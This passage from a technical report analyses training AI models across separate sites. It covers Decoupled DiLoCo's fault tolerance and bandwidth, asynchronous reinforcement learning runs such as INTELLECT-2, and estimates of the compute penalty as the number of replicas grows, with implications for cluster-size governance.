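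Fast replicas process more data between exchanges than slow ones, so the synchroniser gives them more weight. A replica's weight is the number of tokens it has processed multiplied by its average number of tokens per step. Suppose replica A has taken 24 steps of one million tokens each. Replica B has older chips and has taken only 12 steps of the same size. Replica C has lost half its chips and has taken 24 steps of half a million tokens each. Their weights are in the ratio 24 to 12 to 6. B and C have processed the same amount of text, but C counts for half as much because Google's team considers an update better if the same number of tokens went into fewer, larger steps.

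The team also changed how the synchroniser averages pseudo-gradients. Pseudo-gradients from different replicas are almost at right angles, and the average of 16 of equal length is only a quarter as long as each one. Plain averaging would therefore shrink the outer step as replicas are added. Google's method averages the lengths and directions separately, so the step keeps its size. With 16 replicas and a model of 2 billion parameters, this raised the average score on image tasks from 28.2 to 33.6 percent.

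A replica that stalls briefly resumes with slightly old weights and catches up as new fragments arrive. After a longer absence, a replica copies the weights and AdamW's running averages from a healthy replica, then applies the fragments that arrived during the copying. A new replica joins the run the same way.

The remaining difficulty is staleness. A slow replica computes its update from older weights than the others are using, so the update may point in a direction that no longer helps. *HeLoCo* (2026) warns that such updates can be counterproductive or even destabilise asynchronous versions of DiLoCo, and proposes comparing each one with the outer momentum and correcting it where necessary. *Cosine-Gated Adam-Decay* (2026) points out that Decoupled DiLoCo bases an update's weighting on how much text the replica has processed, with no explicit term for the age of the weights it started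 from. Google limits the problem by keeping the interval short and restricting how far behind a recovering replica may fall.

### Chip failures

Google's team measured the benefit as goodput, the share of allotted chip time spent on useful training steps. They simulated the failures because no one had 1.2 million chips available for such a test. Failures occurred at random at a rate of one per chip per year, a deliberately harsh assumption, and each removed a whole block of connected chips for a random period. The table gives the resulting goodput. "Elastic" data-parallel training can drop the failed block and continue with the others, but the whole run pauses for tens of seconds each time.

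| Simulated set-up | 150,000 chips | 600,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel, not elastic | 72% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Data-parallel, elastic | 88% | 69% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled, 2 replicas | 94% | 80% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled, 8 replicas | 98% | 94% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled, 16 replicas | 99% | 96% | 93% | 86% |

Eight replicas with 1.2 million chips in total reach 88 percent, the same as elastic training on 150,000 chips. Each replica has 150,000 chips and fails as often as a cluster of that size, but its failures no longer stop the other seven.

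Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026), compares the 88 percent with the 27 percent for training without elasticity, which is the weaker of the two baselines. The same run would finish about one and a half times as fast as it would with elastic training, which Google already uses. At 150,000 chips the advantage is only about 11 percent, and it would be smaller if chips failed less often than once a year. Even so, a developer has a commercial reason to split a large run into independent replicas within a single building, and software that does this can also connect replicas in different cities.

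### Model quality

The team got the benchmark scores by training real models, on thousands of chips rather than millions. To imitate the failures, they shrank the batch of text at each step by the share of chips the simulation removed. Douillard gives average scores of 64.1 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4 percent for data-parallel training.

The paper's results for a 5-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens are consistent with this. Data-parallel training without failures scored 70.1 percent on text tasks and 58.7 percent on image tasks. Eight decoupled replicas, with failures at the rate expected of 1.2 million chips, scored 69.8 and 58.6 percent. These gaps are too small to mean much, since the image score for data-parallel training ranged from 58.5 to 59.4 percent across failure rates.

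In shorter runs, Decoupled DiLoCo did slightly worse than data-parallel training on images. Its models with 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters, each trained on between 26 and 141 billion tokens, scored 0.6, 2.1 and 0.9 percentage points lower on images, while their text scores were within a point of data-parallel training. The gap seems to disappear with more data. A 2-billion-parameter model trained on 1.3 trillion tokens with Decoupled DiLoCo scored higher than its data-parallel counterpart on both text and images.

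Using more replicas increases goodput but may reduce model quality. In failure-free tests of the 2-billion-parameter model, doubling the replicas from eight to 16 left the text score unchanged but lowered the image score from 37.6 to 33.6 percent. The team expects larger models and longer training to reduce this loss, but did not train a large model with 16 replicas.

### Bandwidth between regions

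Google's best-known bandwidth figure also comes from a simulation. It assumes a 5-billion-parameter model trained across eight data centres, with one second of computing per step. Links of 0.84 Gbit/s are enough to keep the chips busy 95 percent of the time, while data-parallel training needs 198 Gbit/s to do the same.

A rough calculation supports the lower figure. One fragment is a twenty-fourth of the model, or about 0.83 gigabits at four bits per parameter. To average it among eight data centres, each must send about 1.75 times that amount, or 1.5 gigabits, in two seconds. This requires about 0.7 Gbit/s, a little below the simulated figure. Without the four-bit compression, the requirement rises to 3.3 Gbit/s. In a separate test on a 2-billion-parameter model, using four bits instead of 16 raised the error by 0.09 percent, while using two bits raised it by 32 percent.

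Google also tested the method over real distances, training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight replicas in four regions of the United States: one in the Midwest, two in the South, three in the West and two in the Great Plains. According to Douillard, the links between the regions carried 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which data centres can often get from existing connections. Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, linked servers count as one cluster above 25 Gbit/s, and these links carried 8 to 20 percent of that.

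The distributed run was about as fast as the same run in a single data centre, because each exchange finished within one training step. Data-parallel training over the same links was more than 10 to 20 times slower. The team calls the second comparison "somewhat contrived", since a company planning data-parallel training across regions would reserve far more bandwidth. The comparison with a single data centre doesn't have this problem and matters more to a developer who wants to use several sites, but it covers only speed. The quality comparisons come from the models of up to 9 billion parameters.

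### Mixed chips and late arrivals

A developer who collects chips from several places will probably have a mix of types that run at different speeds. Google's team tested such a mix by training a 2-billion-parameter model on eight replicas, half of them on one generation of Google's TPU chips and half on another. The slowest replicas were 18 percent slower than the fastest, and the team added another 10 percent of random variation in speed.

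| Synchroniser's rule | Goodput | Text tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all eight replicas | 84% | 54.4% | 37.6% |
| Quorum of one, no grace window | 100% | 51.4% | 25.7% |
| Quorum of one, with grace window | 100% | 55.3% | 37.0% |

When the synchroniser waited for every replica, the faster chips lost time. With a quorum of one and no grace window, no replica waited, but the model was much worse because the synchroniser usually updated the shared weights from a single replica's work instead of an average. A short grace window let it collect work from several replicas at a time, which restored the quality without slowing the chips. Asynchronous training therefore still depends on replicas reporting at roughly the same time. The chips differed in speed by only 18 percent, so the test does not show how the method would cope with a mixture of new data-centre chips and much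 slower consumer hardware.

The team also added chips part-way through a run, as a company might do at night when fewer customers use its models. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 128 billion tokens with four permanent replicas, and let one to 12 extra replicas join for half of the work while keeping the total computation the same. With four extra replicas, the run took 75 percent of the original time, and with 12 it took 62 percent. Benchmark scores barely changed.

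Those times match simple arithmetic. If the run does half its work at normal speed and half at four times that speed, it takes 0.5 + 0.5/4 of the original time, or 62.5 percent. The team probably calculated the times from the number of replicas instead of measuring them, so they show what happens if joining takes no time. Data-parallel training did much worse in the same comparison. It took 2 percent longer with four extra replicas than with none, and needed 12 to save any time, because the whole run had to stop whenever a new replica copied the model.

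In Decoupled DiLoCo, a site joining a run can start from a copy of the model that is up to 24 steps old, so the other sites can keep training while it receives the copy. The set of sites in a run can therefore change from one day to the next, which complicates any rule that has to define a single run.

### Asynchronous reinforcement learning

Pre-training across sites requires every site to hold and update a replica of the model. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out because most of the work is running the model on practice problems rather than changing its weights. Any computer that can run the model can generate attempts at these problems without communicating with the others.

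In the synchronous version, all the attempts come from the current model, so the generating chips have to wait for each update and the training chips have to wait for each batch of attempts. Asynchronous reinforcement learning removes both waits. The generating sites use a copy of the model that is a few updates old, while a central cluster trains on attempts they have already sent. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) argue in *INTELLECT-2* that staleness does less harm here than in pre-training. A correct solution to a mathematics problem is still correct if an older version of the model wrote it, whereas an outdated pseudo-gradient may point the wrong way.

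In 2025, the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, in this way. It started from QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model, and trained it on 285,000 mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program could check. Volunteers around the world generated the attempts on their own hardware, and a trusted central cluster made all the updates to the model. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that more than 800 machines took part and describes the run as the largest in decentralised reinforcement learning up to that time.

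Each round used 4,096 attempts, 16 for each of 256 problems. A correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one 0, with a deduction for missing a target length. Training compares attempts at the same problem, so a problem that the model always solves or always fails provides no training signal. The software discarded these problems and requested more attempts until it had a full batch.

The central cluster sent out far more data than it received. After each round, it sent the whole model, 62 gigabytes, through a network of relay servers, which took 14 minutes on average at about 590 Mbit/s. The attempts that came back were only text. If each one was 10,000 tokens long at four bytes per token, a full round of them would total about 160 megabytes, less than 0.3 percent of the model's size.

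These times determined how old the attempts had to be. In the experiment with shorter answers, the volunteers needed about 22 minutes after a broadcast to produce enough verified attempts, so a usable batch took 36 minutes including the broadcast. The central cluster took 22 minutes to train on a batch. Using attempts from a model two rounds old allowed 44 minutes for the broadcast and the attempts, so the cluster's chips were almost never idle. With longer answers, the broadcast and attempts took 43 minutes, and two rounds of training took 42 minutes.

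Before the main run, Jaghouar and colleagues tested whether old attempts harm training. A model with 1.5 billion parameters improved as quickly with attempts up to four rounds old as with fresh ones. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because larger models became unstable more easily in their experiments. The instability had causes other than staleness, and they had to change the training procedure to prevent collapses.

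Volunteers could also have cheated, for example by running a smaller model to save money, so each machine had to submit a compact record of the model's internal values along with its attempts. Validators recomputed a sample of these values. This is up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the chips can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once. Anyone whose work failed the check lost their place in the run.

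The finished model was only slightly better than the one it started from. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 percent on problems from a 2024 mathematics competition and from 66.1 to 67.8 percent on a programming test, but fell from 83.4 to 81.5 percent on a test of following instructions. Jaghouar and colleagues suggest that QwQ-32B had already undergone so much reinforcement learning that there was little left to gain. The run shows that the logistics work, but it is weak evidence that volunteers can make a model much more capable.

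Its division of labour matters more for rules on clusters. The generating machines did about 4.5 times as many operations as the central cluster, or 82 percent of the total, so an inspector who found only the central cluster would have missed most of the computation. The generating machines were doing inference, the same kind of work as answering users, with little traffic between them, so slowing the links between chips, as Scher and colleagues suggest, would hardly hinder this part of the training.

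### Newer asynchronous runs

The 14-minute broadcast would become a serious problem for larger models. At two bytes per parameter, a one-trillion-parameter model takes up 2 terabytes and would take seven and a half hours to send at the same speed. Several groups solved this in 2026 by sending only the weights that have changed. Reinforcement learning adjusts most weights so slightly that they stay the same after rounding to 16 bits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that sending only the changes reduced the data by a factor of more than 100 in a live test over the public internet. The receiving machines reconstruct the new model exactly, so training is unaffected. The same reduction would cut the seven and a half hours to less than five minutes. *AuroraRL* (2026) uses the same property to train on chips in scattered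 locations.

Commercial developers have adopted the approach for large models. Cognition, which makes AI programming tools, released the coding model SWE-1.7 on 8 July 2026. According to LLM Reference's *SWE-1 Models by Cognition*, the company trained it with reinforcement learning, starting from the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 Code. That model has one trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token (Cloudflare, *Moonshot AI Kimi K2.7 Code now available on Workers AI*, 2026).

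Cognition updated the model on a cluster in the United States and generated attempts at sites in the United States, Canada, Malaysia and Australia. It used several sites because smaller groups of chips were easier to get at short notice than one large cluster, according to ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a summary of a company talk. The programme entry for another talk, CoreWeave's *Training Cognition SWE-1.7* (2026), lists sending compressed weight updates between data centres, controlling staleness and tolerating frequent hardware failures among the engineering problems. A commercial developer therefore spread one training run across four countries without regulatory pressure.

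Asynchronous training is also useful when distance is not the main problem. *DORA* (2026) describes a system that keeps several versions of the model in use, so that short attempts don't have to wait for long ones. Its developers used it on thousands of chips to train a model with about 500 billion parameters, and generated attempts up to 6.2 times as fast. Prime Intellect's software for trillion-parameter models replaces the weights in the middle of an attempt, so the beginning and end of one answer can come from different versions. It drops attempts that began with too old a version.

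At the small end, generating attempts no longer requires data-centre chips. Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes using a single Nvidia B200 chip to update a model with 8.3 billion parameters, while Macs anywhere, linked by home internet connections, generate the attempts. Each Mac needs a new version of the model every several minutes, which is about 9 gigabytes if sent in full. Pluralis compresses these transfers because training becomes unstable when weights or attempts arrive late.

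## How much compute is lost, and does the loss grow with scale?

When sites train separately and merge their work only occasionally, the resulting model is usually slightly worse than one a single cluster would have produced with the same number of operations (FLOP). The compute penalty is how many times more FLOP the separate sites need to reach the same quality. If the penalty is 1.25, a run of 10^25 FLOP spread over several sites yields a model that one cluster could have trained with 8 × 10^24. The penalty does not include compute lost while chips sit idle, waiting for a slow link or a repair.

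Benchmark scores measure the penalty only coarsely. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo roughly matched data-parallel training on benchmarks, but a gap too small to show up there can still correspond to a lot of lost compute. Researchers therefore compare evaluation loss, the model's average prediction error on text it did not train on. Evaluation loss can rise if the sites synchronise rarely, if they compress their messages, if there are many replicas, or if each site has too little memory for a model of the right size.

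### Eight replicas or fewer

Most estimates of the penalty rest on a March 2025 study by Charles and colleagues. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using both data-parallel training and DiLoCo with one, two, four and eight replicas. The replicas synchronised every 30 steps. Every model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that gives the best model for a fixed amount of compute, so all models of one size used the same number of operations. For each combination, the team searched over learning rates and batch sizes and kept the best result. Tuning models with 4 and 10 billion parameters this way would have taken too much compute, so the team predicted good settings for them from the smaller models and trained them on up to four replicas.

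The table compares DiLoCo's loss with that of data-parallel training at the same size.

| Parameters | Loss, 2 replicas | Loss, 4 replicas | Loss, 8 replicas | Extra compute, 4 replicas | Extra compute, 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% | 52% | 123% |
| 335 million | +0.1% | +0.9% | +2.0% | 21% | 52% |
| 1.3 billion | +0.2% | +0.5% | +1.3% | 11% | 31% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% | 6% | 26% |
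| 4 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run | 6% | – |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not run | 6% | – |

Charles and colleagues published losses but no estimates of extra compute, so the compute figures here are calculated from their results. They found that the loss of data-parallel training is proportional to N^−0.0953, where N is the number of parameters. At six FLOP per parameter per token and 20 tokens per parameter, compute is 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². If DiLoCo's loss is higher by a fraction x, the compute penalty is therefore a factor of (1 + x)^(2/0.0953), or about (1 + x)^21. With four replicas at 10 billion parameters, DiLoCo's loss was 0.29 percent higher, which gives a penalty of 1.06. With eight replicas at 2.4 billion, it was 1.1 percent higher, which gives 1.26.

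The exponent is so large because loss responds weakly to compute. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by only about 3 percent, so even a 1 percent gap takes a lot of extra compute to close. The conversion is approximate. Between the 4- and 10-billion-parameter runs, the data-parallel loss fell more slowly than the fitted curve implies, and at that slope the 0.29 percent gap corresponds to about 9 percent more compute instead of 6.

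The estimated compute loss also depends on the baseline. DiLoCo with a single replica is ordinary training in one cluster, plus an outer step every 30 steps. It saves no communication, but it beat data-parallel training by 0.1 to 0.4 percent at every size up to 2.4 billion parameters and by 0.19 percent at 10 billion. A developer with one large cluster could use it. Compared with this stronger baseline, two replicas at 10 billion parameters only match it, whereas they beat data-parallel training by 0.19 percent. Four replicas need about 11 percent more compute than the stronger baseline, and eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters need about 36 percent more.

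On the other hand, the table compares each method at its own best batch size, which favours data-parallel training because it does best with small batches. Small batches limit how many chips can work at once, so a developer in a hurry uses larger ones. As the batch grows, data-parallel training gets worse quickly and falls behind DiLoCo with two replicas, then four, and eventually eight. A developer using large batches may therefore lose little or nothing by splitting the run.

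Developers also often train smaller models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Charles and colleagues repeated some of their runs with four and 16 times as many tokens, on up to four replicas, and found essentially the same pattern.

### Does the gap keep closing?

For any fixed number of replicas, the gap in the table shrinks as models grow, at least up to 2.4 billion parameters. Charles and colleagues fitted a separate curve of the form L = A × N^−a to each method:

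| Method | A | a |
|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 18.129 | 0.0953 |
| DiLoCo, 2 replicas | 18.768 | 0.0969 |
| DiLoCo, 4 replicas | 19.762 | 0.0992 |
| DiLoCo, 8 replicas | 21.051 | 0.1018 |

The DiLoCo curves start higher but fall faster, so each crosses the data-parallel curve. For four replicas, the crossing is at N = (19.762/18.129)^(1/0.0039), or about 4 billion parameters. It is at about 2.5 billion for two replicas and nearly 10 billion for eight. If these curves held for much larger models, splitting a frontier run among eight sites would save compute.

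The larger runs confirm this for two replicas but not for four. At 4 billion parameters, the curves predicted no gap for four replicas, but they trailed by 0.27 percent. (The paper prints 0.18 percent, but its reported losses, 2.230 and 2.224, differ by 0.27 percent.) At 10 billion, the curves predicted that four replicas would be about 0.35 percent ahead, but they trailed by 0.29 percent. The gap narrowed with every increase in size up to 2.4 billion parameters, but not beyond that.

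However, these differences are too small for the curves to predict. For data-parallel training at 10 billion parameters, the fitted curve gives a loss of 2.02, but the actual run reached 2.09, an error more than ten times the gap between the methods. The predicted settings add more noise. At that size, DiLoCo with one replica reached 2.103 with settings from one formula and 2.086 with settings from another, a difference of 0.8 percent, so four replicas may have trailed only because their settings were slightly wrong. The data support a small penalty for four replicas at this size but don't show that it disappears in larger models.

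Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025) later tested larger models and more replicas. In *MuLoCo*, they replaced AdamW inside DiLoCo with Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the strength of an update across its main directions. They tuned the method on five model sizes from 150 million to 3.1 billion parameters, then trained 15-billion-parameter models with one and with 16 replicas. They report that the 16-replica model came close to matching the single-replica one, which is the best evidence so far that a large model can tolerate more than eight replicas.

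### Rare synchronisation and compression

The gaps in the table combine the effects of having several replicas and of synchronising them only every 30 steps. To separate the two, Charles and colleagues varied the interval from one step to 300. Synchronising at every step gave the worst results, probably because the outer momentum suits less frequent updates. From five steps upwards, the loss rose with the interval, but less in larger models. They concluded that replicas of large models can synchronise quite rarely.

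*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports that increasing the interval from 100 steps to 1,000 hardly affected a model with 160 million parameters but clearly harmed models with 600 million and 1.5 billion. This is compatible with the finding of Charles and colleagues, who stopped at 300 steps. The smallest model was also trained on a different set of texts from the 600-million-parameter one, so size may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer can't assume that a large model will tolerate any interval, however long.

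In *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?*, Horoi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) measured how the interval between synchronisations affects loss in a 178-million-parameter model trained with eight replicas. DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.950 at 30 steps to 2.957 at 60, 2.976 at 120 and 3.008 at 240. Synchronising an eighth as often raised the loss by 2 percent, about as much as using eight replicas had already added at the 30-step interval.

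A developer can avoid long intervals by letting the sites train during the exchange, but this can also raise the loss because the sites then work with old information. *LACCO* (2026) compares several ways of doing this on a model with 134 million parameters. With 16 replicas, the best method's final loss was within 1 percent of ordinary DiLoCo's. The final loss was almost 10 percent higher with Eager DiLoCo, in which each replica uses its own latest pseudo-gradient until the average arrives.

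Compression does little harm to training. Sarfi and colleagues trained models with 512 million parameters on eight replicas, synchronising every 15 steps. Data-parallel training reached a loss of 2.69, and DiLoCo, which sends the whole pseudo-gradient, reached 2.76. SparseLoCo reached 2.70 while sending only 3 percent of the values. The researchers suspect it did better than DiLoCo because keeping only the largest changes reduces interference between the replicas' updates. Using two bits per value instead of 32 made no measurable difference.

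SparseLoCo's loss rose under heavier compression, to 2.79 when it sent 0.8 percent of the values and to a useless 4.79 when it used one bit per value. The results come mainly from small models. The largest model with a data-parallel comparison had 2 billion parameters and was trained on 16 replicas that synchronised every 50 steps. Data-parallel training reached a loss of 2.34, SparseLoCo 2.36 and DiLoCo 2.37. By the conversion above, SparseLoCo's gap is worth about 20 percent more compute, but because the losses are rounded to two decimals, it could be anywhere from 10 to 30 percent. For the 72-billion-parameter run with the same method, Sarfi and colleagues say that an exact comparison with centralised training was not feasible.

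### Many replicas

The number of replicas matters much more. In *How Inner Optimizers Shape Replica Scaling*, Belilovsky, Horoi and colleagues (2026) trained 512-million-parameter models on up to 96 replicas with several inner optimisers (those used at each site between exchanges). The sites synchronised every 30 steps, and the total number of tokens was fixed.

| Replicas | AdamW: loss above one cluster | AdamW: compute penalty | Best optimiser: compute penalty |
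|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.7% | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 3.0% | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 32 | 5.3% | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 64 | 8.9% | 8.4 | 2.0 |
| 96 | 11.8% | 16 | 2.4 |

The penalties are again calculated from how the data-parallel loss falls between models with 178 and 512 million parameters. The penalty for AdamW with 64 replicas can be read almost directly from the losses. The 512-million-parameter model ended at a loss of 2.881, while a 178-million-parameter model trained in a single cluster reached 2.880 with about an eighth of the compute. Splitting the larger run among 64 replicas therefore wasted about seven-eighths of its compute.

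Each doubling of the number of replicas also raises the loss by a larger percentage than the last. With AdamW, the loss rises 1.3 percent from 8 to 16 replicas, 2.2 percent from 16 to 32, and 3.4 percent from 32 to 64. Horoi and colleagues found the same acceleration in separate runs with 178 million parameters, where DiLoCo's loss at 128 replicas was 16.5 percent higher than that of data-parallel training.

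Replicas drift apart between exchanges, but this seems to account for only a small part of the extra loss. Belilovsky and colleagues trained a model of 178 million parameters with AdamW on 64 replicas. When the replicas averaged their weights after every step, which left no time for drift, the loss was 9.6 percent higher than with data-parallel training. With an exchange every 30 steps, it was 11.4 percent higher. The two set-ups used different outer optimisers, so the comparison is not exact.

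The main cause is that each replica processes very little text per step, because the total batch is split among the replicas and each share shrinks as more are added. In those runs, each of the 64 replicas processed four passages of 2,048 tokens at a time, so its gradients were very noisy. In data-parallel training, this noise largely averages out before it reaches the optimiser, whereas in DiLoCo each replica's optimiser processes its own noisy gradient before any averaging.

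The order matters because AdamW divides each gradient by its recent typical size. Suppose two replicas compute gradients of 4 and −1 for the same weight, and take the extreme case in which AdamW uses only the current step's gradient. Each replica divides its gradient by that gradient's size, and the results, +1 and −1, average to zero, so the weight doesn't move. Data-parallel training averages the gradients to 1.5 before dividing and gets +1, so the weight moves.

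A longer memory makes AdamW's estimate of the typical size steadier and reduces this error. When Belilovsky and colleagues lengthened the memory in proportion to the number of replicas, the loss fell by 1.2 percent in one test with 512 million parameters and 64 replicas. A larger error remains because AdamW concentrates the noise in a few directions, including some in which a small mistake raises the loss most. Two newer optimisers, SOAP and SPlus, rotate the coordinates before rescaling, which spreads the noise more evenly. With 96 replicas, SPlus ended about 2 percent above its own single-cluster result, compared with 12 percent for AdamW.

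These optimisers need more memory than Muon. They also improve training in a single cluster, so the last column of the table compares the best result at each number of replicas with the best single-cluster result, which came from SOAP. Belilovsky and colleagues describe a rise in loss of less than 3 percent as minimal, but at this scale, offsetting a 3 percent rise would take about twice the compute.

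Changing the outer step also helps. Horoi and colleagues' IsoLoCo method evens out the strength of the averaged pseudo-gradient's main directions before applying it. In the 178-million-parameter model with 128 replicas, this reduced the excess loss from 16.5 to 9.7 percent.

The excess loss from using many replicas is also smaller for larger models. When the model grew from 178 to 512 million parameters, the excess loss at 64 replicas fell from about 11 to 9 percent with AdamW and from 3.1 to 1.4 percent with SPlus. Charles and colleagues found the same trend with two to eight replicas. But the largest models today are hundreds of times bigger than these, and the experiments don't show how far the improvement continues.

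### Models kept small by limited memory

A site that holds a full replica can't train a model larger than its memory allows. Adding more such sites increases the total compute but not the size of the model, so the extra compute goes into training the same model on more text. This still improves the model, but less than a balanced increase in model size and text would.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) estimates how much compute is wasted when training uses nodes (small sites) of 16 Nvidia GH200 chips each. One node can hold a model with about 160 billion parameters. A run of up to two years on seven nodes trains the model on 1.4 times the ideal amount of text for its size and wastes about 4 percent of the compute. With 101 nodes, the run uses 21 times the ideal amount and wastes 63 percent. A run that long would need a huge amount of text, and Rahman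 assumes that the developer has enough without repeating any.

Not all of this compute is wasted. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers deliberately train them for longer than the ideal ratio suggests. Rahman concedes that the estimate is too pessimistic when the excess is modest. But few developers would choose 21 times the ideal amount if they had the memory for a larger model.

The alternative is to split each replica among several sites, as Pluralis did over the internet with the 8-billion-parameter model that *Agora* (2026) describes. This replaces one penalty with another, because the sites then have to compress the activations too. In small-scale tests by Obeidi and colleagues, compressing the activations eightfold raised the loss by 4 percent. That increase would more than double the compute needed, according to the conversion for Charles and colleagues' models.

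### Estimates for thousands of sites

The experiments stop at 128 replicas, so any figure for thousands of sites is an extrapolation. Epoch AI made one in December 2025, which it calls naive. From the results of Charles and colleagues, it estimated that going from one replica to eight requires 1.5 times the compute, and it assumed that every further eightfold increase multiplies the compute by another 1.5. Since 10,000 is 8^4.43, training across 10,000 sites would require 1.5^4.43, or about 6, times the compute.

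Charles and colleagues also fitted a single formula to all their DiLoCo results, with M for the number of replicas: L = 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116. Each doubling of the replicas raises the loss by 0.8 percent, whatever the size of the model. The equivalent compute penalty is a factor of 1.6 for eight replicas and about 9 for 10,000. They found that a formula in which the exponent of N depends on M better predicted the results for 2.4 billion parameters, and they left the right form as an open problem.

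Both estimates contain two opposite errors. They ignore model size, which biases them upward for a frontier run because larger models have a smaller penalty. They also assume that every doubling of the number of replicas carries the same penalty, which biases them downward because each doubling carried a larger penalty than the last in the runs with 512 million parameters. For 64 replicas, Epoch AI's rule gives a penalty of 2.25, close to the best result in those runs but far below the 8.4 for AdamW.

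Rahman's model is more detailed. It multiplies the total number of operations by a series of factors, each between 0 and 1, to estimate how much compute a single cluster would have needed for the same result:

- **Synchronisation interval:** η_H = 1 − α log₁₀ H, where α is about 0.05 for a model with 250 billion parameters. At H = 50 this gives 0.91.
- **Compression:** η_comp is 0.99 at 150-fold compression, based on the Covenant-72B run.
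- **Number of replicas:** η_rep ranges from 0.90 down to 0.15, and is the largest source of loss in most of the runs that Rahman models.
- **Split replicas:** η_act covers the compression of activations and applies only when several nodes share a replica.
- **Model size:** χ covers models that are too small for their compute.

The table shows some of Rahman's results for 100 Mbit/s connections. Here η is the product of the first four factors, and the total penalty is 1/(η × χ).

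| Nodes | Parameters | H | η | χ | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91 billion | 18 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 160 billion | 19 | 0.60 | 0.96 | 1.7 |
| 34 | 160 billion | 19 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 4.3 |
| 101 | 160 billion | 19 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 11 |
| 625 | 250 billion | 19 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 20 |
| 2,880, in pairs | 180 billion | 3 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 8 |
| 4,706, in pairs | 180 billion | 3 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 12 |

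These figures look too pessimistic for a handful of nodes. Rahman's η implies a penalty of nearly 1.7 for seven replicas of a 160-billion-parameter model. Charles and colleagues measured 1.26 for eight replicas of a 2.4-billion-parameter model, and the penalty should be lower for a larger model.

For thousands of nodes, the model may be too optimistic. In the table, 1,440 two-node replicas have a better η than 34 single-node replicas. The two-node replicas synchronise every three steps instead of every 19, but this raises η_H by only about 4 percent, far too little to offset a 42-fold increase in the number of replicas. In the model, more frequent exchanges therefore seem to remove most of the penalty for having many replicas. In experiments by Belilovsky and colleagues, however, most of that penalty remained even when the replicas synchronised at every step.

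Rahman acknowledges that the main weakness of the predictions is how far they extrapolate from the data. The experiments behind the main factors used models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 replicas. The predictions extrapolate by a factor of 10 to 300 in model size and up to 250 in the number of replicas. Splitting each replica across several nodes adds more uncertainty. With eight nodes per replica and cautious assumptions about compressed activations, Rahman's estimate of useful compute at 2,000 nodes falls by 49 percent.

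Covenant-72B provides a partial check because, according to Rahman, it matched Llama-2-70B's quality with substantially fewer tokens. But Llama 2 dates from 2023 and was trained on different data. Better data could offset a considerable loss from distributed training, so the comparison doesn't measure how much compute that method wasted.

### A few large sites or many small ones

The compute penalty is small if a developer divides a run among two to eight large sites, each with room for the full model. Results for four replicas at 10 billion parameters suggest that the company with 60,000 H100s at three sites, for example, would need at most about 11 percent more compute than a single cluster. Its run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP would be equivalent to a single-cluster run of at least 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Nobody has published a comparison of distributed and single-cluster training for a frontier model,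 but the penalty for a given number of replicas has so far fallen or held steady as models grew. With Muon, even 16 replicas seem to carry only a small penalty at 15 billion parameters.

With a hundred sites or more, the penalty is large and the estimates disagree. For about 100 replicas, Epoch AI's rule gives a penalty of 2.5 and Rahman's η gives 3.9. The 512-million-parameter runs with 96 replicas gave 2.4 to 16, depending on the optimiser. None of these figures includes the waste from a model that is too small. There are no measurements for thousands of replicas, and each replica's shrinking share of the batch becomes a problem even for very large models. DeepSeek-V3 used an unusually large batch of 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI. Splitting that batch among 10,000 replicas would give each about 6,300 tokens, fewer than the 8,192 per replica in the 178-million-parameter runs that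 lost 11 percent with AdamW.

The size of the sites therefore matters more than the distance between them, as would the level of any government limit on cluster size. A run on 100,000 H100s needs ten sites if each can hold 10,000 chips, and ten is close to the range that researchers have tested. If each site can hold only 16 chips, the run needs 6,250 sites.

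## How large are the runs trained across separate sites so far?

Developers train across sites in very different ways. Some join their own campuses with dedicated fibre and average gradients after every step, as a single cluster does. Others connect a few large data centres by ordinary long-distance links and use DiLoCo or a similar method to cut the traffic. Smaller groups pool servers or home computers that belong to many people and communicate over the internet. Epoch AI has used the term "decentralised training" for both linked gigawatt-scale data centres and volunteers' machines, although the two differ more than a thousandfold in computing capacity.

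### Lock-step training over dedicated fibre

Microsoft plans to train models synchronously across distant campuses. In November 2025 it announced that it had linked a new data centre in Atlanta to one in Wisconsin, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that all the chips have to update the model at the same time. This is ordinary data-parallel training, with no reduction in traffic.

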